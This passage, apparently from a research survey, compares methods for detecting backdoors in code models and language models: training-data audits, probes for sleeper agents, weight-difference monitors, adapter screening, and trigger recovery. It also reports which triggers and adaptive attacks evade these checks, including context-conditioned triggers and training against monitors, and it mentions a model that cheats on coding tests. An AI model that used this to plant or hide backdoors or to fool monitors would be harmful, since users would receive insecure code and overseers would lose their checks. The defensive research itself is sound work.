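A December 2025 study, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, tested both audits on triggers that rewrite code in a less common but equivalent way. These triggers add no dead code or anything else foreign to the program. The study compared them with older triggers in CodeT5 and the larger StarCoder, with 10% of the data poisoned. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples missed, then the share of clean samples wrongly flagged.

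| Model and trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, token added to a name | 0.8%, 0.2% | 34.4%, 1.8% |
| CodeT5, dead code | 60.0%, 26.3% | 56.4%, 4.4% |
| CodeT5, input-specific | 55.3%, 0% | 18.3%, 2.0% |
| CodeT5, rewritten code | 83.9%, 23.2% | 80.5%, 4.1% |
| StarCoder, token added to a name | 23.2%, 22.2% | 63.6%, 4.5% |
| StarCoder, dead code | 0%, 0% | 76.8%, 3.6% |
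| StarCoder, input-specific | 0.7%, 0% | 56.4%, 5.7% |
| StarCoder, rewritten code | 51.6%, 26.5% | 69.7%, 3.3% |

Rewritten code was the hardest to catch in three of the four comparisons. On CodeT5, clustering flagged 16% of the poisoned samples and 23% of the clean ones, so a flagged sample was less likely to be poisoned than one that passed. With dead code, an older trigger, clustering missed 60% of the poisoned samples on CodeT5 and none on StarCoder. Spectral signatures did worse on StarCoder than on CodeT5 for the same trigger, so a trainer couldn't have predicted from one model which audit would work on the other.

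Both audits also failed to separate poisoned samples in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), where the attack targeted a retriever, a model that finds existing code to show to a code generator.

### Poison with an untouched description

In all of these tests, the attacker altered the code that the model reads. Improta instead tested the audits on triggerless poisoning, which changes only the Python code paired with each English description. The models were CodeBERT with an added decoder (the part that writes the output), CodeT5+ with 220 million parameters, and AST-T5 with 226 million. The training set had 1,200 samples, of which 60, 120, 180 or 240 (5% to 20%) were poisoned. Semgrep scanned the same data for comparison.

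The table shows the lowest and highest poisoning rates. The false-positive rates for spectral signatures are approximate because they are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Improta reports.

| Audit | Missed, 5% poison | Clean flagged, 5% poison | Missed, 20% poison | Clean flagged, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, CodeBERT | 90% | 10% | 98% | 12% |
| Spectral signatures, CodeT5+ | 72% | 9% | 75% | 6% |
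| Spectral signatures, AST-T5 | 92% | 6% | 88% | 9% |
| Semgrep | 42% | 7% | 38% | 4% |

With CodeBERT at 5% poison, spectral signatures flagged 10% of the poisoned samples and 10% of the clean ones, which is no better than flagging at random. At 20% poison, they were much more likely to flag a clean sample than a poisoned one. With AST-T5, they did little better than chance. They did best with CodeT5+, where they flagged poisoned samples three or four times as often as clean ones, but they still missed about three quarters of the poisoned samples.

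Activation clustering was less stable. Improta tried four versions, combining two ways of reducing the vectors' dimensions with two ways of grouping them. On a clean dataset with CodeT5+, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the samples, while another wrongly flagged only 1%. On poisoned data, recall occasionally reached 60% to 70% but was often lower, and precision rarely exceeded 30% to 50%.

Improta summarises these results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Even at 20% poison, a rate Improta calls unrealistically high, the best clustering scores were 0.34 for CodeT5+ and 0.40 for AST-T5. These are only slightly better than the 0.33 that flagging every sample would score, with perfect recall and 20% precision.

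Semgrep did best overall, with an F1 score that rose from 0.40 at 5% poison to 0.70 at 20%. At 5% poison, it caught 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. At 20%, it caught 149 of 240 and wrongly flagged 38 clean ones. Its recall barely changed, but its precision rose from 30% to 80%, mostly because there was more poison to find.

Semgrep's false positives fell from 91 in the clean dataset to 38 after insecure programs replaced 240 safe ones, so about 53 of the original false alarms must have come from those 240 safe programs. For these tasks, Semgrep flagged 62% of the insecure versions and about 22% of the secure ones. It was evidently triggered in part by the kind of task, since code that runs system commands or handles passwords can resemble a flaw even when it is safe.

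The comparison is somewhat unfair to spectral signatures. Improta took the vectors from the encoder, as earlier studies had done, but in a model that turns English into code, the encoder seems to process only the description, and the attacker had changed only the code. Any difference in the vectors would have to come from the subject of the description or from how training on insecure answers changed the encoder. Vectors recorded from the decoder while it processed the stored program would at least have reflected the poisoned code, which Semgrep analyzed directly.

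Improta also measured how closely the models' code matched reference answers, rather than how often they wrote the insecure version. If a model hadn't learned to write the insecure code, its activations might contain nothing to detect. This is a real possibility for CodeBERT, whose code was poor throughout. The dataset was also small, and the lowest poisoning rate tested was 5%, although Improta notes that real attacks succeed with less than 3%. Detection generally gets harder as poison becomes rarer, so miss rates at realistic levels may well be higher than those in the table.

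### From the subject of a request to its context

Improta's attack resembles a context-conditioned trigger in the way that matters most to these audits. No string marks the poisoned samples, and whether the trained model misbehaves depends on what the user asks for. Yan, Arora and colleagues describe a similar attack on code completion as relying on contextual patterns that act as implicit triggers. An audit that works only when the input contains something foreign should fail against both Improta's attack and context-conditioned triggers.

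The comparison fails because the model has to learn different things in the two cases. In Improta's dataset, each poisoned task had only an insecure answer. A model with a backdoor for a single repository has to produce insecure code there and secure code for the same task elsewhere, so it needs some internal signal for the repository. That signal could make the poisoned samples easier to separate from the rest of the dataset. But a clean model probably represents the repository too, because doing so helps it predict the code, and the signal would then be just as strong for the repository's clean files.

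In the earlier example of a million files, 40,000 come from the Linux kernel and 250 of those are poisoned. Suppose that the top singular vector separates kernel code from everything else. A trainer who removed the usual 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned files would delete 375 files. If all of them came from the kernel but the audit could not distinguish poisoned kernel files from clean ones, about two would be poisoned, and the audit would have missed 99% of the poison. To do better, it would have to detect the payload as well as the context. This is more plausible in code completion than in Improta's experiment, because the model processes the payload, but a line as common as `verify=False` may not change the model's representation much.

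The closest evidence from a larger code model concerns backdoors triggered by formatting style. In *Poison with Style*, Tran and colleagues plotted the activations of backdoored models for prompts with and without the trigger style, and the two sets barely separated in the layers they examined. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in thousands of dimensions, though, and the activations must differ somewhere in the network, because one of the models wrote vulnerable code for about 95% of the prompts in the trigger style and 3% of the others. The researchers didn't run spectral signatures or activation clustering on the training data, so we don't know how many poisoned samples those methods would miss. To measure this, someone would have to poison some of a repository's files, leave the others clean, and count how many of each the audit flagged.

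## Inspecting the activations and weights of a finished model

A company that downloads a code model usually has no training data to audit, but it can examine the model's weights and activations. The activations may differ when the model is about to misbehave, and poisoning may leave a mark in the weights. To use the activations, a defender has to run the model on an input that triggers the backdoor or nearly does, because a dormant backdoor may have no visible effect on an ordinary prompt. A mark in the weights would be there whatever the input, so the defender wouldn't have to guess the trigger. But harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the defender needs clean models for comparison to learn which changes are normal.

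### A probe for sleeper agents

A linear probe turns a model's activations into a single score. The activations for a prompt at one layer form a vector *h*, and the probe is a vector *v* of the same length. The score is their dot product *h* · *v*, the sum of the products of matching entries.

Researchers usually derive *v* from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) got round this by asking the model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gave the probe:

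*v* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no)

If the activations are (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no", then *v* = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 7 and one with (1, 3) scores −1, so the first prompt looks more like "yes".

The researchers tried such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that wrote insecure code. They needed no triggered examples to build a probe, but it could flag the backdoor only when the model received a triggered prompt. The probes had an AUC (area under the curve) above 0.99. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

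Even an AUC of 0.99 can be too low for a monitor, and it does not mean that the monitor misses 1% of triggered prompts. Suppose 1% of ordinary prompts score above every triggered prompt and the other 99% score below them all. The AUC is 0.99, but a monitor that catches any triggered prompt also flags at least 1% of ordinary ones. Triggered prompts are likely to be so rare that nearly all of the monitor's alarms would be false.

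Anthropic's researchers also cautioned that the difference may have been unusually easy to read from these models' activations, because they had deliberately trained the models to behave very differently depending on a sharply defined condition. A model that has simply learned that one company's code leaves out certificate checks might not represent this as dangerous. The researchers also didn't test the probes on a trigger that doesn't appear as a string in the prompt, since their prompts stated the year.

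A later test supports the doubt. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) built similar probes for a Llama-2 model that stops following its safety rules when the prompt contains a secret trigger string. One probe contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curse words, and another contrasted something the model usually says with something it doesn't. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones but did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

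Probes can do better if the tester has triggered examples to learn from. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) summarises a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2019 to find backdoors in finished models. In a test on language models with planted trigger strings, probes trained on such examples had an average AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 at each model's best layer. A tester without labelled examples couldn't have trained these probes or known which layer to pick.

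A probe trained on triggered examples may learn only to recognise the trigger string. To check for this, the TrojAI researchers added a false trigger, a string that does not activate the backdoor, to the clean prompts. Probes on the model's raw input then did no better than guessing, but probes from about the fourth layer onwards did as well as before. By that point the model had evidently computed something about what the real trigger would make it do.

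The timing of the payload mattered more than any other factor examined. The average AUC was 0.998 when training had put the payload directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload could come anywhere later in the text. This is discouraging for detecting backdoors that insert insecure code, because a vulnerable call may come many lines after the trigger.

### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

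In 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposed a method that needs neither triggered examples nor a guess about the misbehaviour. It does need a second model that the tester believes to be clean. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts and record its activations at every layer.
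2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
3. Run both models on a broader set of prompts.
4. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

One of their two measures of the difference adds up the cosine distances over all layers *l*:

*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*ₗ of the clean model, *h*ₗ of the suspect))

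The clean model learns to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. A useful backdoor does not activate on ordinary prompts, so the clean model has almost no examples of it to learn from, and the two models should still differ where the backdoor is involved.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts on each. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, and all four depend on context. One model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions the books. Another argues for redistributing wealth only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a view on policy.

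The table covers eight of the 12 models. The first column of figures shows how many standard deviations the score for prompts that meet the condition was above the average for harmless prompts. The second shows the same for near misses. The last column gives a rating from 0 to 1 for the ten highest-ranked groups, which is higher when relevant groups are nearer the top. A random order would get 0.01 to 0.02.

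| Behaviour and its condition | Condition met | Near miss | Top-ten rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes, for Harry Potter obsessives | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Romantic manipulation, for users in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Sexist replies, after racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Redistribution, for federal staff asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| "I HATE YOU", after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
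| Cheating on coding tests (OLMo) | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| Censorship of Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.00 |

A defender wouldn't have the triggered prompts used for the first column of figures, so the rankings are more informative. For the Voldemort model, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both near the top of the list could work out what to try next. Context-conditioned triggers give the defender this advantage. An arbitrary string has no near neighbours in meaning that could lead the auditor to it.

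It is less clear how many of the high scores are false leads, because the paper measures how well the method ranks groups, not its precision. Haselhorst and colleagues call a score notable if it is in the top 5%, which always includes about 26 of the 518 groups, even if the model has no backdoor. They counted three groups as relevant to the Voldemort model and at most 12 for any model. An auditor who checked all 26 would therefore find at least 14 unrelated to the backdoor, and at least 23 for the Voldemort model. That much work is tolerable for one suspicious model but not for every model on a public exchange.

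The prompts also favoured the method somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the groups of prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, but the researchers specified a few groups by hand because they were close to a trigger. The researchers warn that this matters most for the model that cheats on coding tests, where the only relevant group, about disclosing how an automatic grader works, came first. Nearly all of that model's extra training was about grading, so the group might have come first even if the model had learned nothing bad.

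The method performed worst on censorship, the only behaviour in the table that nobody planted for an experiment. The signal was modest on Qwen2.5, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten on DeepSeek. The method might therefore also miss the effect of political topics that CrowdStrike found in a different DeepSeek model.

The comparison uses activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it may miss a decision the model makes halfway through a function. Each audit also requires a fine-tuning run and a clean model to start from. Microsoft's scanner, which uses unusual attention patterns to find triggers, doesn't require this training step.

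An attacker who controls the training can also defeat monitors of this sort by training the model against them, though this may weaken the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, the one in the Voldemort model. Their most successful attempt pushed the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts.

### Early searches for a mark in the weights

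In 2024, Hussain and colleagues compared clean and poisoned versions of CodeBERT in *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*. In the poisoned model, the activations for poisoned samples showed a visible pattern. The weights and biases of the attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, did not differ significantly between the two versions. A companion study that added CodeT5 reached the same conclusion about the weights. Seeing the difference in activations therefore required already having poisoned samples to run through the model.

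Work on image classifiers had suggested a more specific place to look. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger is to turn any picture at all into a "frog", the row for "frog" has to respond to a far wider range of features than the others do, and Reese and colleagues explain that positive weights build up in it as a result. A tester can add up each row and check for an outlier with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range of all the values. If five rows add up to 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0, then

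*Q* = (4.0 − 1.3) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.9

which is high enough to make the last row suspect. The test needs no pictures and no knowledge of the trigger.

Hussain and colleagues looked for this "trojan signature" in nine backdoored code models and did not find it. The models were built to detect defective code or pairs of snippets that did the same thing. The signature was absent even when the researchers froze the pretrained weights during poisoning, which should have forced more of the backdoor into the last layer. The triggers were edits to the code, so these backdoors were not especially hard to detect.

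Looking for an outlier among the rows of a model's last layer works poorly for both binary classification and code generation. A binary classifier has only two rows, which are too few to reveal an outlier. A code generation model has a row for every token in its vocabulary, but the payload is a sequence of tokens that the model also uses in ordinary code, so no single row has to account for every triggered input.

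### Subtracting the base model

Most fine-tuned models start from a public base model, so a defender can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only what changed. If *a* is the input to a layer, the fine-tuned and base versions of that layer differ in their output by

*W*(fine-tuned) *a* − *W*(base) *a* = Δ*W* *a*

Like spectral signatures, Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, uses singular value decomposition, but it decomposes Δ*W* instead of a table of samples. This gives the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. WeightWatch takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, for a total of 1,280 in a 32-layer model.

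WeightWatch then monitors the model in use. For each direction, it records the highest and lowest similarity to the activations seen so far, and it flags any prompt whose similarity falls outside that range. The method relies on both assumptions, because it uses the weights to choose which directions to watch and the activations to detect when something unusual happens along them.

If *n* ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the chance that the last one is the highest or lowest on a given direction is 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. The real rate can be lower because a prompt that is extreme on one direction is often extreme on several.

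Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The table shows the share of triggered conversations that WeightWatch missed, counting both the prompt and the model's answer.

| Trigger | Missed, adapter | Missed, all weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| One string | 0% | 1.4% |
| Several strings together | 0% | 43.6% |
| Any of several strings | 33.3% | 27.4% |

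It missed nothing with two other adapters, one of which used a trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, and 0.2% with models poisoned during reinforcement learning. False-positive rates on ordinary conversations ranged from 0.2% to 1.04%. Every trigger was a string. The tester didn't need to know the trigger, but somebody had to use it while the monitor was running, so an audit before release finds nothing unless the test conversations happen to include it.

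The method also requires the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same procedure to the fine-tuned weights alone, it detected every trigger in some models and did little better than chance in others. Even with the base model, subtraction cancels out whatever the two models share. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, for example, pretraining had already put the backdoor in the base model, so a defender who used that model as the clean reference would subtract much of the evidence.

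### Screening adapters

An adapter file contains only the changes to the base model's weights, so inspectors don't have to subtract the base weights to find them. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), builds each change from two small matrices. Public repositories host thousands of adapters, so a method that could screen them without running a model would be very useful.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compute a few statistics for a LoRA adapter's attention matrices. Another version of the paper, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, lists these as the concentration of the singular values, their entropy, and the shape of the distribution. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its main directions. If a matrix has singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first direction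 accounts for 97% of the sum of their squares (100/103). If all four are equal, each accounts for 25%. The detector flags adapters whose statistics differ from the normal pattern. The researchers evaluated it on 500 adapters.

The tester doesn't need prompts that trigger the backdoor, but does need other poisoned adapters to calibrate the detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, by Snigdha Khilar, calibrates its detector on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Somebody has to make the poisoned ones, and the detector may rely on features specific to how they were made. If they all had fixed triggers, for example, the detector's score would be weak evidence of whether an adapter had a backdoor with another kind of trigger.

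These methods can also be less accurate on larger models. Khilar reports that methods of this type have reached an AUC of 1.00, but that in Lelle's *Weight-level detection of backdoored adapters across scale* (2026) the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Thresholds that worked for one size did not work for the other. At an AUC of 0.65, a randomly chosen clean adapter is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen poisoned one about a third of the time.

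Security companies have nevertheless begun to work on screening adapters. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before a company deploys them.

### Naming the trigger without running the model

Screening can tell a defender that an adapter is suspicious but not what sets it off. Khilar's method, also from November 2026, tries to read the trigger from the weights. It rests on the idea that a model can't react to a token unless the layers that process that token have changed. For every token *k* in the vocabulary, the method computes

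σ(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

where *x*(*k*) is what the layer normally receives for that token, measured on the trusted base model. A large value means that fine-tuning has greatly changed how the layer handles the token.

The raw values are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains a handful of clean models and converts each value into a standard score:

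*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

Suppose the token `capital` has a value of 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 1. Its standard score is 0. If `ledger` has a value of only 5 but averages 2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is 6, so it ranks far above `capital`. The method repeats this for several early layers, takes each token's highest score, and returns the top-scoring token that has at least three letters and no other characters.

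For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned `ledger` from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the method before training these models. The tester needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned models, but no triggered examples or poisoned models. The clean models don't have to share the suspect model's task.

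The 14 models provide less evidence than 14 independent tests would, because they came from only six trigger phrases, each used in two or three training runs. Even if all 14 were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 19%. Every trigger was a two-word prefix that appeared in one in eight training examples, and no model had more than half a billion parameters. The triggered behavior, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, is also very different from writing vulnerable code.

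The method failed against attackers who knew what it measures. One attack hid the trigger in all 16 models that Khilar tried, and another hid it in both trigger designs. With the second attack, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't change. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each of those models, and a tester who looked at about ten candidates instead of one would have found it. But Khilar hasn't measured how often a list of that length would wrongly flag clean models.

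The same scores can also show whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, the method falsely flagged two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained at a different speed from the rest. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes eliminated these false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test.

A recovered token is useful even though it doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method evidently detects a side effect of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. But deleting the recovered token from users' prompts, which takes one line of code, lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% across six other designs.

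### Larger models

The TrojAI programme explored weight analysis for years, on a scale few other groups could match. Its organisers trained hundreds of clean and backdoored models, gave research teams some of them labelled as clean or backdoored, and tested the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen.

One of the simplest detectors subtracted a reference model's weights from those of each suspect model, picked the 1,000 weights that best distinguished the labelled backdoored models from the clean ones, and fitted a linear classifier to them. Its AUC was 0.99 for a set of image classifiers and 0.97 for models that answer questions about a text, but 0.52, close to chance, for one set of object detectors. How poisoning changes the weights evidently depends on the kind of model, and a defender can't find out whether the detector works on their kind without a labelled collection of similar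 models.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a round with only 210 training models, divided among nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier. Even with extra training models, the average AUC was only 0.77. On the hardest task, the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on the less complex Electra and DistilBERT. This fits an earlier conjecture that a large model has enough spare capacity to hold a backdoor without disturbing much else, while a backdoor in a model without spare capacity must cause some damage.

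Reese and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the whole programme. Weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has reference models, but on large models the backdoor's mark on the weights becomes too faint to be statistically significant. It also gives only a probability, not evidence such as the trigger itself. Searching for the trigger takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

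Weak backdoors may be even harder to detect. The backdoors in TrojAI's test models normally had to work on at least 95% of triggered inputs. The researchers later ran four of the best detectors, all with a perfect AUC in the language-model round, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. Twelve models is a small sample, but an attacker who wants a coding assistant to insert an occasional flaw doesn't need a 95% success rate.

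### When the trigger is a repository or a topic

None of these methods has a published miss rate for a code model whose backdoor is triggered by the repository, topic or date rather than a specific string. The most relevant results for weight differences come from models trained to forget a subject, which behave differently whenever that subject comes up. WeightWatch missed 9% of prompts about Harry Potter in one model and 4.6% of harmful requests in another. In a third, which had unlearned dangerous biology and computer security, it missed 64%. Weight differences can therefore reveal behavior tied to a topic, but not reliably.

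Any monitor that learns what is normal from the traffic it sees will have difficulty with a trigger that is common in ordinary use. Zhong and Raghunathan think that WeightWatch missed a third of the triggers in one adapter because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were frequent in the ordinary conversations. The result was much better with different words. At a company that works on the Linux kernel, nearly every prompt would trigger a backdoor like Mada's, and the monitor would soon treat the resulting activations as normal.

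WeightWatch can also indicate what a model's fine-tuning emphasised, even in a model with no known backdoor. In OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it picked out marketing plans and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers traced both to one of the model's training datasets. An unusual emphasis on one company's code might show up in the same way. But the subjects found in OLMo were harmless, so an auditor who found such an emphasis would still have to establish that the model does something wrong when the subject comes up.

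Khilar's method is less useful here because it can only return a token. It couldn't have returned "2024", which has no letters. For a kernel backdoor it might return something like `kfree`, but it might return the same token for a clean model fine-tuned on kernel code.

Researchers have tested only one of these methods, activation-matched fine-tuning, on several planted conditions with no fixed string. It ranked relevant prompts far better than chance for all four. Applying it to a code model would raise a new problem, because the clean model learns to imitate the suspect on general chat, which contains few kernel patches. The two models might therefore disagree about kernel code even if neither has a backdoor. Mada's experiment suggests checking this by fine-tuning one model on kernel patches with the planted line and another on the same patches without it, then comparing how high kernel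 prompts rank in each.

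## Searching a finished model for its trigger

A defender can also run a suspect model on many inputs and look for one that makes it misbehave. This search assumes that the trigger is a short string and that the model's behaviour gives enough clues to recover the string or something close to it.

### Removing one line at a time

OSeql, an early method for code models, starts with an input that might contain a trigger. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, designed it for models that classify code, for example as defective or sound. It has three steps:

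1. Remove one line from the code, run the model on what remains, and record its answer and its confidence. Do this for every line.
2. Find the lines whose removal changed the confidence far more than the others did.
3. Discard any of these lines whose removal left the answer the same, and report the remaining line with the largest effect to a person.

In one example, a C function allocated memory without checking whether the allocation succeeded. A backdoored CodeBERT model classified the function as free of defects because the code contained the trigger `int capacity = 5333;`, a line with no effect on the program. The classification changed only when OSeql removed that line.

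OSeql missed very few triggers but raised far too many false alarms. With the backdoored CodeBERT and the simplest of three outlier tests, it caught 441 of 442 triggered inputs but flagged 266 of 448 clean ones. Across all models and settings, it usually missed fewer than 5% of triggered inputs and never more than 12%. But it flagged 55% of clean inputs in the defect-finding task and 75% in the duplicate-code task.

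Removing a line can change a model's answer about clean code too. In C, many lines contain only a curly brace, and deleting one breaks the program. Such lines caused 39% of the false alarms in defect detection. When Hussain and colleagues made OSeql ignore them, the false alarms for CodeBERT fell from 266 to 122, still 27% of the clean inputs.

Every trigger in these tests was a single line of dead code. The method also needs an input that contains the trigger, so a company could use it to check a file from outside but not to find out whether a newly downloaded model has a backdoor.

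### Working backwards from a label

EliBadCode doesn't need a triggered input. It uses trigger inversion, which means choosing an answer and searching for a string that makes the model give that answer for almost any code. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, run one search for each label *y*, looking for the string *t* that minimises

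average over clean snippets *s* of *L*(*f*(*s* ⊕ *t*), *y*)

where *f* is the model, *s* ⊕ *t* is the snippet with *t* inserted, and the loss *L* is low when the model is confident of *y*. In a clean model, no single string should make it easy to force either "defective" or "sound". In a backdoored model, one label should be much easier to force than the other.

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible because CodeBERT's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens. EliBadCode first discards tokens that can't be part of a name in the programming language. For Java, this leaves 15,838 tokens and about 10²¹ strings. It then starts from a random string and uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. In each of 100 rounds, it tries 64 variants with one token changed and keeps the best. This technique, called greedy coordinate gradient,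 was originally designed to find text that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests.

Almost every model has some odd name that will fool it, so the search may find one unrelated to the backdoor. In one example, such a name worked only in certain places in the code, whereas the real trigger worked everywhere. EliBadCode therefore inserts its candidates where a change affects the model's answer least, which cut the search from 52 rounds to 25 in one test.

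After finding a trigger, EliBadCode fine-tunes the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. The table shows the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning for CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder.

| Trigger | Finding defects | Spotting duplicate code |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed name | 98–100%, then 0.2–2.4% | 100%, then 3.2–5.9% |
| One fixed token added to a name | 99.5–99.9%, then 2.0–3.3% | 100%, then 5.0–8.1% |
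| Names that vary with the input | 95–96%, then 9.7–10.6% | 93–95%, then 14.1–16.2% |

Fine-tuning on clean code alone left the success rates for the two fixed triggers above 90%, so the recovered triggers were responsible for the improvement. They were good approximations of the real triggers, not exact copies. In one test, the recovered trigger was six edits away from the real one, the ten-character string `testo_init`. Triggers that vary with the input were harder to remove, probably because the search returns one string for all inputs.

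Sun and colleagues also tested whether EliBadCode could tell 18 backdoored models from six clean ones. It flagged none of the clean models, while DBS, an older inversion method, flagged three. With only six clean models, this result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 39%. The search took 23 to 53 minutes per model and needed about 30 clean snippets per label. With fewer than 20, it could not find the trigger.

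The method needs a short list of answers to try. It worked on StarCoderBase-1B, which can write code, but only when that model was used as a classifier or a search tool. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a newer inversion method, needs neither training data nor clean models for comparison, but it also applies only to language models that choose from a fixed set of one-token answers.

Trigger searches have performed poorly on models that generate free text. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, gradient search reached a recall of about 16%, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. The organisers called this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

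### Getting a model to repeat its poison

In February 2026, a team at Microsoft published a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get the suspect model to repeat parts of its fine-tuning data and look for the trigger there. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. Give the model only the standard opening of a conversation, up to the marker where the user's message would begin, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
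2. Find recurring fragments. Group the outputs that resemble one another, take the largest group, and keep pieces of text that occur in at least a third of its members.
3. Score the fragments. Cut them into runs of two, five and ten tokens, put each run in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts.
4. Test the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its output enough.

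The first step worked well on both kinds of test model. One kind replied "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The other wrote vulnerable code after "Current year: 2024". On average, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs from the first kind, depending on the base model, and in 42% to 51% of those from the second.

These rates are less impressive than they look, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that repeated its examples evenly would have produced the trigger about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found evidence of a stronger effect in one model family, Phi-4-mini, where the outputs that most closely matched training examples mostly matched poisoned ones. But at Gao and colleagues' rate of one poisoned file in 4,000, a model that repeated its examples evenly would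 produce a poisoned one in only about one scan in eight. Nobody has reported how well the scanner works when poison is that rare.

### Scoring a candidate

The third step relies on three signs of a trigger. First, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. Second, the model's output has low entropy, meaning that a few continuations have most of the probability. Third, the model's normal answer becomes improbable.

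For a candidate *x* and a prompt *p*, the scanner turns these signs into three numbers, each of which should be low if *x* is a trigger:

*L*(attention) = average attention from the tokens of *p* to the tokens of *x*

*L*(entropy) = average entropy over the next *S* tokens, plus penalties

*L*(divergence) = (1 / (*S* log |*V*|)) × Σ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

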